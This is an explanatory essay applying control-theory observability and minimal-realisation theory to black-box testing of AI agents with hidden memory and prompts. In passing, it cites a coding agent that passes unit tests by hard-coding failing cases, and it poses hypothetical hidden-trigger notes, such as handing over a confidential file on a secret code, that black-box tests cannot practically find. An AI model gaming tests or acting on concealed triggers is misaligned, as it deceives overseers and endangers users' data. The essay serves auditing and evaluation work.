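# Can black-box tests reveal an AI agent's hidden state? Observability and realisation theory applied to agents with memory

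## What an AI agent's hidden state is, and what a black-box test sees

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act over many steps, call tools, read what they return and keep notes for later. Its next action depends on the message it has just received and on information it carries over from earlier. A person testing the agent from outside usually sees the messages but not that information. From the 1950s onwards, researchers in control theory and automata theory studied when a machine's inputs and outputs determine its internal state, and much of what they found applies to any system with a memory.

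Suppose two copies of an office assistant run the same model under the same instructions, and give matching answers to a tester's two hundred questions. Only copy A has a stored note, from an earlier conversation, that invoices above £5,000 need a manager's approval. A week later, each copy receives an invoice for £6,000. Copy A asks for approval, while copy B pays. The test couldn't reveal this difference because none of its questions involved invoices.

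Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) describe a related, general problem in *Position*: a score does not identify a property of agents if two agents can have the same score but differ in that property. In one of their examples, two coding agents pass every unit test, one by hard-coding the failing cases and the other by repairing the algorithm. Those agents follow different policies, or rules for picking actions. The two office assistants follow the same policy and differ only in their state, which is what they carry with them.

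### State, input, output and transition

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, took the idea of state from Newton. The future motion of a set of particles depends only on their present positions and momenta and on the forces that act on them from now on. The positions and momenta are the state, the forces are the inputs, and any variable an observer can measure directly is an output. In general, the state is the least information about the past that "suffices to predict the effect of the past upon the future". A tester therefore doesn't need the exact words in copy A's notes to predict its behaviour, because two differently worded notes amount to the same state if they have the same effect on all later behaviour.

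A transition function gives a system's later state from its earlier state and the inputs in between. Kalman required that the function leave the state unchanged over zero time, and that future inputs have no effect on the present state. He also required that running the system from Monday to Wednesday give the same result as running it to Tuesday and then continuing from Tuesday's state. This last condition is the hardest to meet, because Tuesday's state must hold everything from before Tuesday that still affects the system's behaviour. An agent's latest message therefore can't serve as its state, and neither can the whole visible conversation if the agent also consults notes.

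For an agent that works in separate steps, the general model has two lines:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = h(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here x is the state, u the input (a user's message or the result of a tool call), y the output (a reply or a new tool call) and w a random term. We need w because a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then usually draws one at random. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) also treats language models as stochastic dynamical systems. It uses one noise term that affects the state and another that affects the measurement, as control engineers usually do. In a chat agent the two terms overlap, because the drawn token goes into both the reply and the text that the model reads at the next step.

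When the model includes chance, one pair of differing replies proves little, so the tester has to compare probabilities. Two states are indistinguishable when every permitted sequence of inputs gives the same output probabilities from both. The definition uses sequences because some differences appear only after several inputs. For example, a note reading "after three refund requests, alert the owner" may not change the reply to the first request. An assistant with this note and one without it are distinguishable by this definition, even if they responded alike to the inputs the tester chose.

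A step can be any convenient length. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) describes a bare language model in this form, with one step per token. The state is a window of the last *c* tokens. At each step the oldest token drops out, the others move one place along, and the newly chosen token fills the gap. A user who can see all of that text can see the state, but the paper also shows that a hidden system prompt prevents this.

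### The parts of a present-day agent

An agent has more parts than a bare model, and they change for different reasons.

| Part | Role in the model | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed parameters, inside f and h | Retraining, or a switch to another model |
| System prompt | State | The developer or operator |
| Conversation in the context window, with tool calls and results | State | Every exchange |
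| Retained reasoning | State | The model's own output, and the product's rules for keeping it |
| Stored memory | State | The agent, or whoever else can write to the store |
| Files and tools | Usually environment | The agent, other programs, other people |

The weights are the numbers set by training. The context window is the text a model can take into account in a single request, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, likewise says that the model retains nothing between requests, so the software resends the system prompt, the project's instructions and every earlier message and tool result each time. In this setup, the software around the model holds the agent's memory.

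*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, models the agent's action as a sample from a policy with frozen weights. The policy takes in the system instruction, the current observation and the entries the software has just retrieved from the memory store. The survey distinguishes the whole store from the retrieved entries, and a tester should too. Only the entries retrieved for today's message can affect today's reply, but the state has to include the whole store because the software may retrieve different entries next week. Copy A's line about invoices, for example, was in the store throughout the test but never reached the model.

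Two agents with identical visible transcripts can still differ in the reasoning they retain. Anthropic explains in a second guide, also titled *Prompt caching*, that its newer models keep their earlier reasoning in context by default, while on other models a new user message removes it. When a conversation grows too long, OpenAI's servers can compact it into an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" forward in fewer tokens. The developer receives this hidden state and passes it back with the next request, but cannot read it.

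An input can even change which weights an agent uses. When a safety classifier flags certain requests in Claude Code, the software can rerun them on a fallback model, and the session then continues on that model. The state of such an agent should therefore include which model is running, even if each model's weights never change.

### Where the agent ends

Files are hard to classify as part of the agent's state or part of its environment, and papers differ on where to put them. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) counts as state all the information an agent retains at a given step, which may include code, file systems and the values that outside services return. For an agent working in a company's digital workspace, *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) instead assigns the files, service configurations and system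 logs to a latent state of the environment, and leaves the agent with a history of what it has seen and done.

Either choice works mathematically, as long as everything that affects later outputs is treated as state or input. But the choice changes what a result means. "The test determined the agent's state" is a much larger claim if the state includes a million documents, so readers can't tell how much the tester learned unless the report says what counts as state.

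If a programmer edits a source file that Claude Code has already read, the copy in the conversation doesn't change, so the file and the copy become two variables with different values. CLAUDE.md, a project's main instruction file, works similarly. The software reads it when a session starts and holds it in memory, and an edit takes effect only after the user clears or compacts the conversation or restarts the program. A tester therefore needs the copy in memory to predict the next reply, but the version on disk to predict replies after the next compaction.

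El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, treat the initial environment, including the file system and any caches, as part of the input to an agent test. This makes sense when the tester sets up and records the environment. When the tester is working with a live system whose files other people edit, they don't have that control, and it is better to count those files as hidden state.

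### Why a cache usually adds nothing

Servers store some of the model's intermediate numbers, known as keys and values, to avoid processing the same text again for every new token. This cache mostly doesn't count as hidden state, even though it can be very large and resembles memory. Kalman's state is the least information needed to predict the future, so anything the agent's software could recompute from the rest of the state adds nothing to it.

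Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* why the text determines the whole cache in standard transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer carries a vector for each token from layer to layer. It computes each key and value by applying fixed weight matrices to that vector, and rotates the keys according to the token's position. Each layer's vectors are computed from those of the layer below, starting with the model's numerical codes for the tokens. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with and without the cache on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, always taking the most probable token, and the outputs matched exactly. These models are small, but the argument does not depend on size. Anthropic also says that caching has no effect on the responses from its own service.

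There are two exceptions. Some servers discard part of the cache to save space, and the discarding methods that Qasim and colleagues tried reproduced only 5–28% of the full model's tokens. Predicting such a system requires knowing which entries survive. The other exception arises when response time counts as an output. Servers respond faster to cached prompts, and *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used response times to detect caches shared across users at seven providers. A tester who measures response times there could learn something about other people's prompts. This makes the cache part of the state for that tester, though not for one who records only text.

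### What a tester may be able to do

In a black-box test, the tester supplies inputs and records outputs without looking at weights, activations or stored memory. Testers still differ greatly in what they can do.

- Converse: send messages and read the replies. A member of the public with a chat window often has only this. Each question enters the context, so asking it changes the state under test.
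- Reset: return the agent to a known starting state. Opening a new chat does not do this if stored memory survives from the old one.
- Fork: copy the whole state and run different tests from the same point. Anthropic offers developers a fork that starts a new session from a copy of the old one's history. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* defines a session as the conversation history, meaning prompts, tool calls, results and responses, so a memory store outside the session needs copying separately.
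- Read logits: see the scores from which the software computes token probabilities. These are still outputs, only richer ones.
- Read memory: open the store and look. This goes beyond a black-box test.

Resetting an agent and replaying the same questions is a poor substitute for forking it, because its replies may randomly differ the second time and leave it in a different state. A developer who writes the full context into each request can avoid this by sending the earlier replies back as fixed text. Sending back an encrypted item works the same way, so the developer can fork even a state that nobody outside the provider can read.

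Logits greatly reduce the number of queries a tester needs. Suppose one state gives the answer "yes" with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51. A tester who sees only sampled answers needs about 39,000 from each state to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With the logits for that answer, one reading from each state is enough.

### Two meanings of "observability"

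Software engineers also use the word observability, and they build products under that name for AI agents. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data from running programs, defines it as the ability to understand a system's internal state by examining its outputs. This is consistent with control theory, but OpenTelemetry adds that developers must instrument the system to make it observable, which means writing code that emits traces, metrics and logs. According to OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, they have added enough instrumentation when they can troubleshoot a problem without adding more.

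In control theory, a system is observable if its inputs and outputs over some period determine its state at the start of that period. Kalman's work supplies a formal test for linear systems. Observability depends on f and h, so an engineer who adds a log changes h and creates a different system, which may be observable even if the original was not. Logs are neither necessary nor sufficient for observability. An agent with no logs might reveal its state through its replies, while an agent with a detailed trace of every tool call might still have an unread note that the trace doesn't mention.

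### Possible, feasible, permitted

Claims that a test can or cannot reveal an agent's state mix up three questions. Is there any sequence of inputs whose outputs would reveal the state? Could anyone find and run enough such tests in a reasonable time? Does the tester have the access those tests require?

Suppose an agent's notes contain an instruction to hand over a confidential file to anyone who types a certain 12-character code of lower-case letters and digits. Sending that code would distinguish this agent from one without the instruction, so a black-box test can in principle tell them apart. But finding the code by trial could take 36¹² attempts, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸, which would last about 150 million years at a thousand attempts per second. A tester who was allowed to read the notes would find the instruction in about a minute.

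Sometimes the only obstacle is also the tester's limited access to the agent. If the agent's memory holds a note to greet the next visitor in French and then delete the note, a single question reveals the note but also causes the agent to delete it. The tester can try a different question on the same state only if they forked the agent beforehand.

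## When outputs determine the state: Kalman's observability

A speedometer shows a car's speed but not its position, and a thermometer in a chemical reactor shows the temperature but not the mix of chemicals. Engineers often need the unmeasured quantity to control the machine. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), Kalman asked how to recover such quantities from as few measurements as possible.

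His answer covers linear systems, in which each new value is a weighted sum of earlier ones:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

The state x is a list of n numbers. The matrix A, a table of weights, carries the state forward by one step. B adds the effect of the input u, and C turns the state into the reading y. The tester knows all three matrices and every input, and for now the readings contain no noise. The system is observable if the tester can work out the starting state, x(0), from a finite number of readings.

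### The rank test

A single reading usually contains fewer numbers than the state, so many starting states could have produced it. Later readings help because A mixes the state variables, and a variable that C misses today may affect what C picks up tomorrow. The first three readings are:

y(0) = Cx(0)

y(1) = CAx(0) + CBu(0)

y(2) = CA²x(0) + CABu(0) + CBu(1)

The tester can calculate every term that contains an input and subtract it, which is how the University of Notre Dame's *Lectures on Linear Systems Theory* (2024) derive the test. What remains is a set of linear equations in which x(0) is the only unknown. Stacking the coefficients from the first n readings gives the observability matrix, in which each semicolon starts a new row or block of rows:

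O = ( C ; CA ; CA² ; … ; CAⁿ⁻¹ )

The system is observable if and only if O has rank n, meaning it has n independent rows, none of them a weighted sum of the others. Full rank is sufficient because n independent equations in n unknowns have at most one solution. It is also necessary because, if the rank is below n, some nonzero vector v satisfies Ov = 0, and the starting states x(0) and x(0) + v then give the same n readings under any inputs.

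If the first n readings don't tell those two states apart, no later reading will. Sontag (1998) proves this in *Mathematical Control Theory* by counting dimensions. The proof uses the set of vectors v that the first k readings don't detect, meaning that Cv, CAv and so on up to CAᵏ⁻¹v are all zero. The next reading either removes at least one dimension from this set or leaves it unchanged. If the set is unchanged, A sends every vector in it back into the set, so no later reading will detect any of them. The set starts with n dimensions and can shrink at most n times, so it stops shrinking by the nth reading.

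This bound depends heavily on linearity. A system of ten binary variables has 1,024 states. If the system is linear, the bound is nine steps after the initial reading, whereas Sontag's general bound for finite machines is 1,022.

### Position and velocity

Let the state be the position and velocity of an object moving along a line, and let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). At each step the position increases by the velocity, which stays the same. If the instrument shows position, then C = (1, 0). Suppose it reads 3 and then 5. The first reading gives the starting position, and the second gives 3 plus the velocity, so the velocity is 2. The observability matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and its rank is 2.

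This works only if the tester knows the inputs. If a motor had also pushed the object forward by 1 during that step, the tester would subtract 1 from the second reading and find a velocity of 1.

If the instrument instead shows only velocity, then C = (0, 1). CA is also (0, 1), so the observability matrix has two identical rows and rank 1. The instrument reads 2, 2, 2 forever, whether the object started at position 3 or 3,000.

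The vectors v for which Ov = 0 form the unobservable subspace. Here it consists of all vectors (d, 0), which are pure shifts in position. Two states are indistinguishable exactly when their difference lies in this subspace. Dahleh and Verghese, in *Observability*, call a state unobservable if no input can distinguish it from the zero state. Calling every other state observable would be misleading, because the velocity gauge can't identify the state (3, 2) even though it lies outside the subspace. Kalman's 1960 paper avoids this problem by applying the word "observable" to quantities calculated from the state, so with the velocity gauge, velocity is observable and position isn't.

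The hidden quantity can also be a combination of variables. In 1963 Kalman described a circuit in which the current depends on the applied voltage and on the difference between two internal variables, the magnetic flux in a coil and the charge on a capacitor. The voltage changes the sum of these variables, but the sum never affects the current. The sum is therefore reachable but unobservable in Kalman's four-part decomposition, which sorts variables by whether inputs affect them and whether they affect outputs. Gilbert (1963) made the general point that unobservable systems can behave in ways that no measurement of their outputs reveals.

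### The state at the start and the state now

Observability concerns the state at the start of a test, but a tester who wants to predict what happens next needs the state at the end. A system is reconstructible if past inputs and outputs determine its present state. Suppose an agent's software empties its notes at midnight. At one minute past, a tester who knows this rule knows that the notes are empty, even though nobody can find out what they contained before.

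Sontag gives the smallest example, a system whose state becomes zero after one step and whose output is always zero. No test can distinguish any two starting states, but after one step the tester knows the state is zero. For linear systems, observability always implies reconstructibility. The converse holds whenever the matrix A is invertible, because the tester can then run the equations backwards from the present state to the starting state. Kalman assumed an invertible matrix in his 1960 paper, so he didn't need to separate the two properties. He separated them in lectures in 1968, noting that what he had earlier called observability was really reconstructibility, which he now called constructibility.

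Detectability is weaker than either. It requires only that any unseen part of the state shrinks towards zero. Suppose the state contains a number that never affects the output, and the system multiplies that number by a at each step. If a = 0, the number is zero after one step, so the system is reconstructible. If a = 0.5, the number never reaches zero, but less than a thousandth of it is left after ten steps, so the system is detectable. If a = 1, the number never changes and the tester can never learn it, so the system is not detectable.

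A tester can track the present state by running a copy of the model beside the real system. The copy receives the same inputs, and the tester corrects it whenever its predicted output differs from the real one. Kalman showed that, with the right correction, the copy of an observable system reaches the exact state after at most n readings. In the position example, the right correction adds twice the output error to the next position and once the error to the next velocity. The copy starts at (0, 0). The first reading is 3, so the error is 3 and the copy moves to (6, 3). The second reading is 5 but the copy predicted 6, so the error is −1. Without correction, the copy would move to (9, 3). The correction brings it to (7, 2), the object's true state at that moment. If the system is only detectable, a suitable correction makes the copy's error shrink gradually toward zero.

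Predicting the outputs the tester already records requires even less. Once further rows of the observability matrix are just weighted sums of earlier rows, the next output is a weighted sum of the last n outputs, plus terms from known inputs. With the position instrument, the next reading is twice the latest one minus the one before, so readings of 3 and 5 are followed by 7. With the velocity gauge, the next reading equals the last one, so the tester can predict it perfectly without knowing where the object is.

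A tester with a velocity gauge needs to know an object's position only if they have to predict something other than velocity, such as when the object will hit a wall. Prediction therefore requires only the part of the present state that affects the outputs being predicted. Detectability is enough if the error in the state estimate has time to fade before the prediction is made. A tester who records an agent's chat replies but wants to predict its payments may have the same problem as someone who has to predict a collision from velocity readings alone.

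### Passing the test and still seeing almost nothing

The rank test gives a yes or a no, and real readings contain noise. The observability Gramian measures how strongly each part of the state shows up in the outputs. For N readings it is:

W = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + … + (Aᵀ)ᴺ⁻¹CᵀCAᴺ⁻¹

The superscript T means swapping rows and columns. If two starting states differ by the vector d, then dᵀWd is the sum of the squared differences between their outputs over the N readings. This sum is zero when d lies in the unobservable subspace, provided N is at least n, and tiny when d is nearly invisible. If each reading has independent noise of variance σ², then σ²W⁻¹ gives the error variances of the best linear unbiased estimate of the starting state. For two readings of position, the error variance is σ² for position and 2σ² for velocity, which is larger because the tester obtains velocity by subtracting one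 noisy reading from another.

Now suppose the velocity gauge also picks up a thousandth of the position, so that C = (0.001, 1). The rows of the observability matrix, (0.001, 1) and (0.001, 1.001), are independent, so the system passes the test. But W has an eigenvalue of about 5 × 10⁻¹³. If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.01, two readings give the position with a standard error of about 14,000. A thousand readings would reduce it to about 1.7.

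A longer run doesn't always help much. For example, a hidden number might halve at each step while an instrument shows a thousandth of it, with noise of standard deviation 1. Each reading then adds a quarter as much to the Gramian as the one before, and the sum levels off at about 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. The Gramian converges in this way for any stable system, according to course slides from Stanford University. However long the tester watches, the standard error in the starting value stays above 860. To bring it down to 1, they would have to average about 750,000 runs from the same starting state, which they can do only if they can reset or fork the system. The present state, however, is easy to estimate, because after 20 steps the number has shrunk to less than a millionth of its starting value.

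Sontag proves that if a continuous-time linear system is observable, its outputs over any period, however short, determine its state. In practice, according to the University of Notre Dame's lectures, the inverse of the Gramian may be very sensitive to noise over a short period, so engineers use estimators that take in readings one after another.

*Measures of unobservability* (Krener and Ide, 2009) extends this kind of measurement to nonlinear systems using two quantities, an unobservability index and an estimation condition number. An engineer can estimate both without differentiating any equations, by simulating the system from slightly different starting states and comparing the outputs. This suits systems whose equations are unknown or unmanageable, but the engineer must be able to set the starting state, which for an agent means editing its memory.

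### When the choice of input matters

In a linear system, the output is the sum of one term from the starting state and one from the inputs. When a tester compares two starting states under the same inputs, the input term cancels. Every choice of input, including no input at all, is therefore equally good for telling states apart.

This no longer holds when the input multiplies the state. Let x be a hidden number that never changes, and let the output be y = ux, where u is the input. An input of zero gives an output of zero whatever x is, so it reveals nothing about x, even if repeated. An input of 1 reveals x in one reading. If the readings are noisy, the size of the input matters too, and an input of 0.001 is no better than the weak instrument above. In the same way, none of the two hundred questions put to the two office assistants could reveal the note about invoices, because each acted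 as a zero input.

Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, found a rank test for smooth nonlinear systems of the form dx/dt = f(x, u), y = g(x). They start with the output function g and calculate how fast the output changes while the tester holds the input at a constant value u. This rate is the gradient of g multiplied by f(x, u), which is also a function of the state. They differentiate it in the same way, and continue with every permitted constant input in every order.

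If the tester can't tell two states apart, even by varying the input, each of these functions must have the same value at both. Hermann and Krener take the gradients of the functions at a given state. If n of the gradients are independent, at least one function has different values at any two different states close to that one, so the tester can distinguish the state from its near neighbours. For a linear system, the gradients are the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on, so the test reduces to Kalman's. The inputs add only constants, which have zero gradient.

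The multiplication example fits this form if z is the output and changes at the rate ux while x stays constant. The gradient of the output with respect to (z, x) is (1, 0), and the gradient of its rate of change is (0, u), so the two are independent for any nonzero u. The system passes because the test pools the results of all permitted inputs. A tester restricted to u = 0 could learn z but not x.

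Passing this test guarantees less than passing Kalman's. In one of Hermann and Krener's examples, the input moves a state x along a line, and the outputs are cos x and sin x. The system passes the test at every x, but x and x + 2π are indistinguishable. This doesn't affect prediction, since both states lead to the same outputs. A system can also fail the test even though its outputs determine its state. If x is constant and the output is x³, the test fails at x = 0 because the gradient is zero there, yet the cube root of one reading gives the state exactly.

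Outside linear systems, n readings may not be enough. Kalman's 1968 lectures include a system with a single state variable, a number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles the number and drops the whole part, and the output is the number's first binary digit. Starting from 0.8125, which is 0.1101 in binary, the first four outputs are 1, 1, 0, 1. Each reading gives one more digit of the starting state, so determining an irrational starting state would take infinitely many readings. Each step also discards the digit just read, so after a million readings the tester would know the starting state extremely precisely but nothing about the present state, which is needed for prediction.

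A tester may also need to apply several different inputs to the same starting state, which again requires a reset or a fork. Sontag proves that for discrete-time systems with polynomial equations, some finite set of input sequences separates every pair of distinguishable states. The proof puts no limit on the size of that set, so the tester can't use it to estimate how long the testing would take.

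### Observable by whom, and with what

One of Sontag's exercises concerns a pendulum hanging from a cart. Measuring only the pendulum's angle doesn't make the system observable, because the pendulum swings the same way wherever the cart is on its track. The cart's position alone is enough, because the swinging pendulum pushes the cart. But if the pendulum's mass is negligible, its angle can't be inferred from the cart's position. Measuring both makes the system observable whatever the pendulum's mass.

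Observability therefore depends on which inputs a tester may use and which outputs they record. Hermann and Krener note that states may be indistinguishable only because the modeller has left out real inputs or outputs, and advise adding them. A tester can tell the office assistants apart by sending them a large invoice, but perhaps not if the operator forbids test invoices and any questions about approvals. A claim that an agent's state is or isn't observable means little unless it lists what the tester could send and see.

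Kalman's guarantee that n readings are enough assumes a fixed number of state variables as well as linearity, and an AI agent breaks both assumptions. An agent's memory store grows as it takes notes, and its context grows with each message and shrinks when the software compacts it, so no fixed n limits the number of readings a tester might need. Even if the system were linear and n were fixed at a million, a tester who received one number per reading could need a million readings.

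Hermann and Krener's test relies on gradients, so it needs a smooth system. An agent's written notes can change only in discrete steps, and adding the word "not" may reverse the agent's behaviour. A model's token probabilities vary smoothly with the numerical codes inside it, but a black-box tester can send only whole tokens.

Observability can still be tested when a system's rules change over time, provided the tester knows how they change. *Rank Conditions for Observability and Controllability for Time-varying Nonlinear Systems* (2020) extends the rank test to these systems and applies it to a rocket that grows lighter as it burns fuel. The rocket's state is locally observable except for its yaw angle, the direction in which it points horizontally. The engineer can write down how the rocket loses mass, but a company that uses a commercial agent usually has no such description of what the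 provider changes, or when.

Kalman's tester knows A, B and C before the test begins. Someone with the agent's weights, its software and an exact record of its inputs is in a roughly similar position, and lacks only the hidden contents of its context and memory. Most outside testers don't know the agent's transition and output functions either, so they can't subtract the effect of their own questions. They have to work out both the functions and the agent's state from the same transcript.

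## What input-output behaviour can identify: minimal realisations

A tester who doesn't know a system's matrices has to infer them from a record of inputs and outputs. In 1963 Kalman proved that even a perfect record of how a linear system responds from rest determines only one part of that system, which may be much smaller than the whole.

The record he used is called the impulse response. The tester starts with the system at rest, meaning that every state variable is zero, and sends an input of 1 followed by zeros. Under the equations x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) and y(t) = Cx(t), this pulse moves the state to B, and each later step multiplies the state by A. The outputs are therefore:

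CB, CAB, CA²B, CA³B, …

Any other input is a sum of scaled and delayed pulses, and a linear system adds up their effects. The impulse response therefore determines the output for every input sequence, provided the system starts from rest.

Anyone who has the matrices can calculate these numbers. Kalman wanted to work backwards from the numbers to a set of matrices that would produce them, which he called a realisation. Many realisations can fit the same numbers, and some have more state variables than others. In Kalman's circuit, for example, the voltage can't change the difference between the coil's flux and the capacitor's charge. If the difference starts at zero, it stays there, and the circuit passes exactly the same current as a one-ohm resistor. No voltage applied from rest can therefore distinguish the circuit, which has two state variables, from the resistor, which has none. If the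 difference isn't zero at the start, it shows up in the current until it dies away.

### Four parts of a system

Kalman's canonical structure theorem shows that an engineer can always choose a linear system's state variables so that each falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the inputs can affect it and whether it affects the outputs. This may require replacing the original variables with combinations of them, such as the sum and the difference in the circuit. Many choices are possible, but the number of variables in each group is always the same.

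Agents aren't linear, and Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about nonlinear systems in this respect. An agent's state may not divide so neatly, but the two questions still make sense.

| Can the tester's inputs change it? | Does it affect the outputs the tester records? | Example in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The language in which the user has asked for replies |
| Yes | No | A log of tool results that the agent adds to but never reads |
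| No | Yes | A system prompt that asks for formal English |
| No | No | Saved settings for a tool that the operator has switched off |

Whether a part of the agent's state is reachable or observable depends on who is testing. The system prompt is reachable for the operator, who can rewrite it. The log is observable to anyone who can open it.

Kalman's main result is that the impulse response identifies the part of the system that is both reachable and observable, and "this part alone". An input pulse doesn't affect the unreachable variables, which stay at zero if they start there, and the unobservable variables don't affect the output. The other three parts therefore contribute nothing to the products CB, CAB and so on.

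The condition that the system starts from rest matters for agents. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, point out that from other starting states the outputs depend on the whole observable part, including variables that no input can reach. An agent with a system prompt never starts from rest, because the prompt is there before the tester's first message and can affect every reply. If the prompt is the same in every test, a tester who sees formal English can't tell whether it comes from the prompt or from the model's training, because both explanations fit all the transcripts. They lead to different predictions only if the operator edits the prompt, which the tester can't do.

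### Building a model from five numbers

Suppose a system at rest receives a pulse and then produces the outputs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. How many state variables does it need? B. L. Ho and Kalman published a method for answering this in 1966, which De Schutter (2000), in *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory*, sets out step by step. It begins by arranging the outputs in a Hankel matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place:

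H₂ = ( 1 1 ; 1 2 )

H₃ = ( 1 1 2 ; 1 2 3 ; 2 3 5 )

Each row represents a different past, with the pulse arriving one step ago in the top row, two steps ago in the next and three steps ago in the last. The columns give the output now, one step from now and two steps from now, if no more input arrives. Two pasts with identical rows lead to the same future, so the model can represent both with the same state. Similarly, a row that is a weighted sum of other rows doesn't require another state variable. The number of state variables the model needs is therefore the number of independent rows, which is the rank.

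The determinant of H₂ is 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1. This isn't zero, so the two rows of H₂ are independent and no linear model with one state variable can produce these outputs. The determinant of H₃ is zero because its third row is the sum of the other two, and two state variables are enough.

To build the model, we also need the table shifted by one step, in which the next output replaces each entry of H₂:

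H₂′ = ( 1 2 ; 2 3 )

The matrix A advances the system by one step, so it must turn H₂ into H₂′. This gives A = H₂′H₂⁻¹, which has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). B is the first column of H₂, which is (1, 1), and C = (1, 0). The pulse puts the state at (1, 1), and A then takes it through (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 5) and (5, 8). The output is the first number in each pair, which gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. The model predicts that the next two outputs will be 8 and 13.

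This calculation used only the first four outputs, so the fifth served as a check. More generally, if the smallest realisation is known to have n variables, the first 2n outputs are enough to build one, a result Dahleh and colleagues set as an exercise.

### The smallest model is unique, except for its coordinates

A minimal realisation is one with the fewest possible state variables. Kalman proved that a realisation is minimal exactly when it is both reachable and observable. An engineer can delete any unreachable or unobservable parts without changing the impulse response.

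Dahleh and colleagues use the Hankel matrix to prove the converse. This matrix is the product of the observability matrix from the rank test and a matrix with the columns B, AB, A²B and so on. In a reachable and observable system with n variables, both factors have rank n, and so does their product. A model with fewer variables would have a Hankel matrix of lower rank, so it couldn't produce the same outputs.

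Realisations often have more state variables than necessary because they represent separately quantities that affect the output only in combination. Suppose an assistant keeps one tally of refund requests sent by email and another of requests sent by chat, but reports only the total. A single tally would give the same reports. The difference between the two tallies is reachable but unobservable. Dahleh and colleagues give a linear system with the same structure, in which building a separate model for each input produces two state variables where one would do.

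Minimal realisations aren't quite unique. Here is another one for the outputs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. Let A have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and let B = (1, 0) and C = (1, 0). The state now goes through (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (5, 3). The outputs are the same as before, for this pulse and for any other input, but the second number in the state is now the previous output, whereas in the original model it was the next output if no input arrived.

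The second number in the new model is the original second number minus the original first, so anyone who knows the state in one model can calculate it in the other. Kalman proved that minimal realisations of the same input-output behaviour can differ only by this kind of conversion. If the system's rules don't change over time, a fixed invertible matrix converts the state of any minimal realisation into the state of any other. E. F. Moore had already proved a parallel theorem for finite machines, which Kalman quotes and compares with his own.

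### Why five outputs can't settle the matter

The outputs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 don't guarantee that the next one will be 8. Tether (1970), in *Construction of Minimal Linear State-Variable Models from Finite Input-Output Data*, shows how to count the variables needed to fit a finite list of outputs. Two variables fit these five outputs and are still enough if the sixth is 8. Any other sixth output requires four, because a system with three variables can't follow the two-variable pattern for five outputs and then break it.

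The jump can be much larger. Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, considers a list of outputs that are all zero until the last. After 99 zeros, the smallest model has no state. If the hundredth output is 1, the smallest linear model needs 100 variables, which pass the pulse from one to the next. An agent with a note to forward a file on the hundredth request would look equally simple for the first 99 requests. The agent would need only a seven-bit counter, though, so the rank of a Hankel matrix can greatly overstate the memory a nonlinear system needs.

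A tester can rule out such surprises only by knowing in advance how large the state can be. If it has at most N variables, the first 2N outputs determine all later ones. When two systems of at most N variables agree on their first 2N outputs, the difference between their outputs starts with 2N zeros and is itself the output of a linear system with at most 2N variables. A system of that size can't produce a nonzero output after 2N zeros, for the same reason that the rank test can stop after n readings. Four outputs are therefore enough if the bound is two variables, but a bound of ten requires twenty, and the five outputs above then prove very little.

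The bound has to come from somewhere other than the outputs. Kalman acknowledged this, but also showed that his method correctly models the data so far whenever the rank stops rising within the table. Tether went further and wrote that experimental data give no reason to assume the system has a finite number of state variables. An agent's maker could derive a bound from the sizes of the context window and the memory store, but it would usually be far too large to help a tester.

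Without a bound, a tester may have the right model and not know it. Kalman's example is his doubling system, which outputs the binary digits of its starting number. If that number is a fraction, its digits eventually repeat, and the algorithm finds the fraction after finitely many digits. But there is "no way of knowing when the algorithm has stopped", because the next digit could always break the pattern.

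Noise can raise the rank of a Hankel matrix. If the last entry of H₃ were 5.01 instead of 5, the determinant would be 0.01 and the rank would be three. De Schutter notes that noise will almost always give a Hankel matrix full rank, so the count of variables reflects only the size of the table. Engineers usually deal with this by calculating the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly each independent pattern contributes to it. Here they are about 7.6, 0.39 and 0.003. Most engineers would keep the first two and treat the third as noise, but this is a judgement, because a faint pattern might be real. Researchers who build such tables for language models, with prompts as rows and continuations as columns, have to make the same judgement.

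### An unstable part that cancels out

Kalman's Example 8 shows how much an impulse response can miss. It has three state variables and runs in continuous time, so its equations give rates of change:

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = x₃

dx₃/dt = 6x₁ + 5x₂ − 2x₃ + u

y = x₂ − 2x₁

With no input, the state of this system is a mixture of three modes, or patterns that grow or shrink exponentially. Two shrink, as e⁻ᵗ and e⁻³ᵗ, and the third grows as e²ᵗ, more than sevenfold in each unit of time. In the growing mode, x₂ is twice x₁, because x₂ is the rate at which x₁ changes. The output is x₂ − 2x₁, so the growing mode contributes nothing to it.

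Engineers often describe a system by its transfer function, a ratio of two polynomials that contains the same information as the impulse response. The roots of the denominator are the growth rates of the modes. For this system, it is:

(s − 2) / ((s + 1)(s − 2)(s + 3)) = 1 / ((s + 1)(s + 3))

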